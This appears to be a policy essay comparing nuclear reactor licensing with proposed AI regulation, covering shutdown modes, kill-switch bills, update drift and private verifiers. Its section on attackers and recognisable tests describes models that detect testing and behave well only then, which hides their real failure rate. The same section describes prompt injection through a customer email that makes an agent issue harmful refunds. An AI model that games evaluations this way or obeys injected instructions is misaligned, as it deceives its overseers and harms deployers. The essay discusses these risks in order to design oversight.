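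Supporters of licensing have acknowledged this problem. *Taking control* (2023) proposed prohibiting AI development above a threshold of computing power unless there was affirmative evidence of safety, but conceded that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2024), in *When Code Isn't Law*, argue that nobody can directly analyse deep learning systems or audit them against regulations. They still favour the kind of expert agency that has worked for aviation and nuclear power, which would contain the risks from today's opaque models while supporting research into architectures that people can prove safe.

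A regulator can begin with containment conditions, such as a limit on the refunds a shop's AI system can issue, and add limits derived from proofs as the proofs become available. It would have to say plainly that the early licence certifies containment and not safety. Conditions chosen by judgement also invite box-ticking. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which treats nuclear energy as the most direct parallel to frontier AI, calls for rules that reward real engagement with new risks instead of "superficial adherence to predetermined safety procedures". The nuclear industry has had this problem itself. Davis-Besse's operator kept leakage under the limit of a gallon a minute while acid ate through the reactor head.

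Proposals differ on when developers should have to make a safety case. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which uses the NRC as one of its templates, would require a safety case for releasing a model before developers start building it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) would require one at each of a series of thresholds, but warns that watertight cases for very advanced models may be impossible before training.

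Reactor licensing handles a similar problem in two steps, with a preliminary analysis before construction and a final one before operation. Mistakes in the preliminary analysis endanger nobody outside the site, because a plant under construction contains no fuel. But an AI model may be dangerous before its training is finished. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on unreleased, experimental models. Conditions on network access and monitoring would therefore have to apply during training, long before anyone could write the final analysis.

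Sceptics doubt that the nuclear comparison helps at all. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical governance in each sector. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, also prefers applying existing law to particular uses. This criticism is stronger against an international agency for AI than against operating limits. The draft for the yard truck is very sector-specific, and whoever regulates port safety could adopt it without a general theory of AI.

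### Stopping a service that people depend on

When an LCO is not met and repairs fail, a reactor usually shuts down, and the grid draws its power from elsewhere. AI has no agreed equivalent to this shutdown. Switching off the shop's agent would only inconvenience its customers, but stopping an agent halfway through a payroll run could leave half the staff unpaid, and a hospital that uses a model for scheduling may no longer have people who can do that work.

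Legislators have started to argue about how to weigh the harm of blocking an AI model. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's leaked draft bill would direct a court to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't direct the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. A court that considered only the harm of blocking a model would have no reason to block it, just as a nuclear plant operator who considered only the harm of a shutdown would have no reason to shut down.

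The best answer is to define several safe states in advance. Reactors have several shutdown modes because cooling the plant all the way down can add risk. An AI agent could similarly drop from full operation to acting only with human approval, then to read-only access, then to off. A bipartisan House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require leading AI companies to build the capacity to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it.

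Developers can build a switch that turns an AI system off, but the organisations using the system have to prepare to work without it. If a hospital's agent books 1,000 appointments a day and the remaining clerks can book 200, somebody must decide beforehand which 200 matter most, and the clerks need regular practice. A licence could require both, much as a nuclear plant's licence requires test starts of its emergency diesel generators. A company can also return to the previous model version within minutes, a fallback that reactors lack. That fails only if the old version has the same flaw, which is quite likely if nobody had noticed the flaw before.

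### Attackers and tests that a model can recognise

Unlike a pump that wears out, a person attacking an AI system looks for times when nobody is watching. Attackers can learn what the monitor checks from a published limit, and when it checks from a fixed test interval. Wasil and colleagues describe current models as highly vulnerable to adversarial attacks, and add that making a model robust to attackers may weaken it in other ways.

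A regulator can avoid part of the problem by placing its conditions outside the model. If the gateway blocks an address, the agent can't reach it, even if someone persuades it to try. Companies can also run their tests at random times and show the exact thresholds only to the regulator, but then outsiders can't challenge those thresholds. And no gateway can stop an attacker who hides instructions in a customer's email to make the agent do something permitted but harmful, such as refunding an order that arrived safely. In that case, only the shop's $30,000 cap limits the loss.

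The model itself may also defeat a test. Wasil and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that AI systems could sometimes recognise a testing environment, and that experts expected more powerful ones to be better at it. Say a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of real cases, recognises a fraction *q* of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. The tests will then show a failure rate of

(1 − *q*) × *p*.

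With *p* at 1 in 100 and *q* at 90 percent, the measured rate is 1 in 1,000. Running ten times as many tests would give the same wrong figure more precisely, and nobody can correct for *q* without knowing its value.

Wasil and colleagues suggest testing the inspectors' tools. Researchers could train some models to ignore instructions when they infer that nobody is paying attention, mix them with honest models in a group of perhaps 100, and see whether the tools can identify them when all the models give identical answers. This is like calibrating a hydrogen monitor with gas of known concentration. The test would provide real evidence, but deception that researchers plant may look different inside a model from deception that arises by accident in training.

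The objection is much weaker for the agent's measurable conditions. The hourly probe tests the network and the planted action tests the alarm. The model takes no part in either test, so there is nothing for it to recognise. The objection is decisive only for conditions on what the model will choose to do.

### Updates, and thousands of users of one model

A reactor keeps the same basic design for decades, while a developer may replace a model several times a year. If every update needed a licence amendment, either the regulator would become a bottleneck or the company would keep running a version with known faults.

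Reactor operators already make some changes without prior approval under section 50.59, as do medical device makers under the FDA's change control plans. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would take a similar approach to AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer would have to publish a new report on capabilities and risks when it deploys a "substantially modified" model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a new Commerce Department official would have to define substantial modification by rule within 180 days.

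That rule would need to prevent slow drift. If each update may raise the rate at which an agent attempts forbidden actions by 10 percent over the previous version, seven updates can nearly double it:

1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95.

Comparing every update with the last version the regulator approved would stop this. Frequent updates are also less of a burden than in a power plant, because a computer can rerun thousands of tests overnight. However, repeating a test of a model's behaviour does not remove the weakness described above.

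The number of deployers is a harder problem. A nuclear licence binds one company that runs one plant, whereas thousands of businesses may build agents on the same model. If 10,000 of them each had one reportable departure every ten years, they would file 1,000 reports a year, nearly twice the roughly 563 telephone notices the NRC expects annually from licensees of all kinds. One flaw in the model would also affect all 10,000 at once, like a defect shared by every safety train in a plant.

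Responsibility can at least follow control, with the developer answering for the model version and the monitoring service, and each deployer for its tools, logins and network. FRONTIER would put its duties on developers and leave the states free to regulate how deployers and users apply the models. But a developer and a deployer could each comply and still create a danger together, for instance if the developer tested the model with read-only tools and the deployer gave it access to payments. The developer's licence would have to list the tools used in testing, and the deployer would need permission or new tests to add another.

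Nuclear liability law offers a different way to divide responsibility. It often channels liability to the plant's operator, caps the amount and requires insurance, as Hatz notes. For AI, channelling liability to the developer would encourage the company best able to fix the model to do so, but a deployer that never had to pay might become careless.

One clear advantage of sharing a model is that a developer that learns of a flaw from one deployer can correct it for all of them the same day. By contrast, after a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in 1977, the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island before the accident there.

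### Who would do the checking?

Every draft so far depends on a regulator that can tell a good test from a bad one. Lorica asks who would decide whether a lab's internal model is safe enough to help develop its successor, and who would set the criteria. The NRC has engineers, resident inspectors and decades of event reports. A new AI agency would start with none of these, and most of the people it needed would already work for the companies it regulated.

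FRONTIER would license private verifiers. Each developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to retain one for continuing assessment and give it access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Policy Gradients defends the design because it draws on the industry's specialists and avoids fixing technical standards in law while capabilities keep changing.

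The access to records would be a large improvement, since California is still struggling to get a full list of OpenAI's incidents. The weak point is that the developer chooses its verifier and presumably pays it. The legal analyst Charlie Bullock, quoted by Hashim, warned that the unlicensed evaluators in Anthropic's draft would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". Licensing reduces that danger but doesn't remove it, and FRONTIER itself would require an annual report to Congress on whether verifiers remain independent. Some of the works Hatz reviewed suggest a safer division, in which private auditors check governance and security while a public body evaluates the models wherever safety depends on the result.

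FRONTIER would also give the verifiers a vague standard. They would judge whether precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree about the benefits. FRONTIER would accept more risk from a more useful model, whereas Wasil and colleagues' thresholds would set a ceiling on risk.

The government could act on its own only in an emergency. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, provisionally for up to 45 days and then for 90 days at a time. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, which is more than the EU's AI Act offers a deployer that has suspended a system. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. A FRONTIER order would lapse unless the Secretary made a new finding, whereas a reactor that has exceeded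 a safety limit stays shut until the Commission agrees to a restart. An understaffed department could therefore let an order against a dangerous model lapse by missing the deadline.

Other proposals in Congress would give the government more control. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would ban superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules and a process for reviewing models. Labs would then need permits, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. Under this system, labs would have to give a new Department of Artificial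 Intelligence complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, and the department could adjust its definition of "advanced" AI as the technology changed.

Of these bills, the Sanders and Casar proposal is the closest to nuclear licensing, since nobody may run a reactor while the NRC is still deciding how to regulate it. Under the proposal, a shortage of inspectors would delay the industry instead of putting the public at risk. But useful work would also stop until Congress funded and staffed the department.

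A regulator short of staff might use AI for reviews. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, criticise this idea in nuclear licensing, citing oversimplification and new risks. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) warns that AI could deskill regulatory staff as well as plant operators. An agency regulating AI that relied on models to judge other models would also have to check whether the models shared the same flaws.

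An agency with enough staff and data also needs the freedom to use them. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* objects to executive orders that shortened the NRC's licensing timelines and required it to consult the Departments of Defense and Energy on radiation limits. The institute argues that both departments have an incentive to speed up AI adoption and lack the relevant experience. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that nuclear regulation is being undermined for the sake of AI, whose data centres need electricity. An agency that licensed AI would probably face that pressure more directly, because the government would be trying to help the companies applying for licences.
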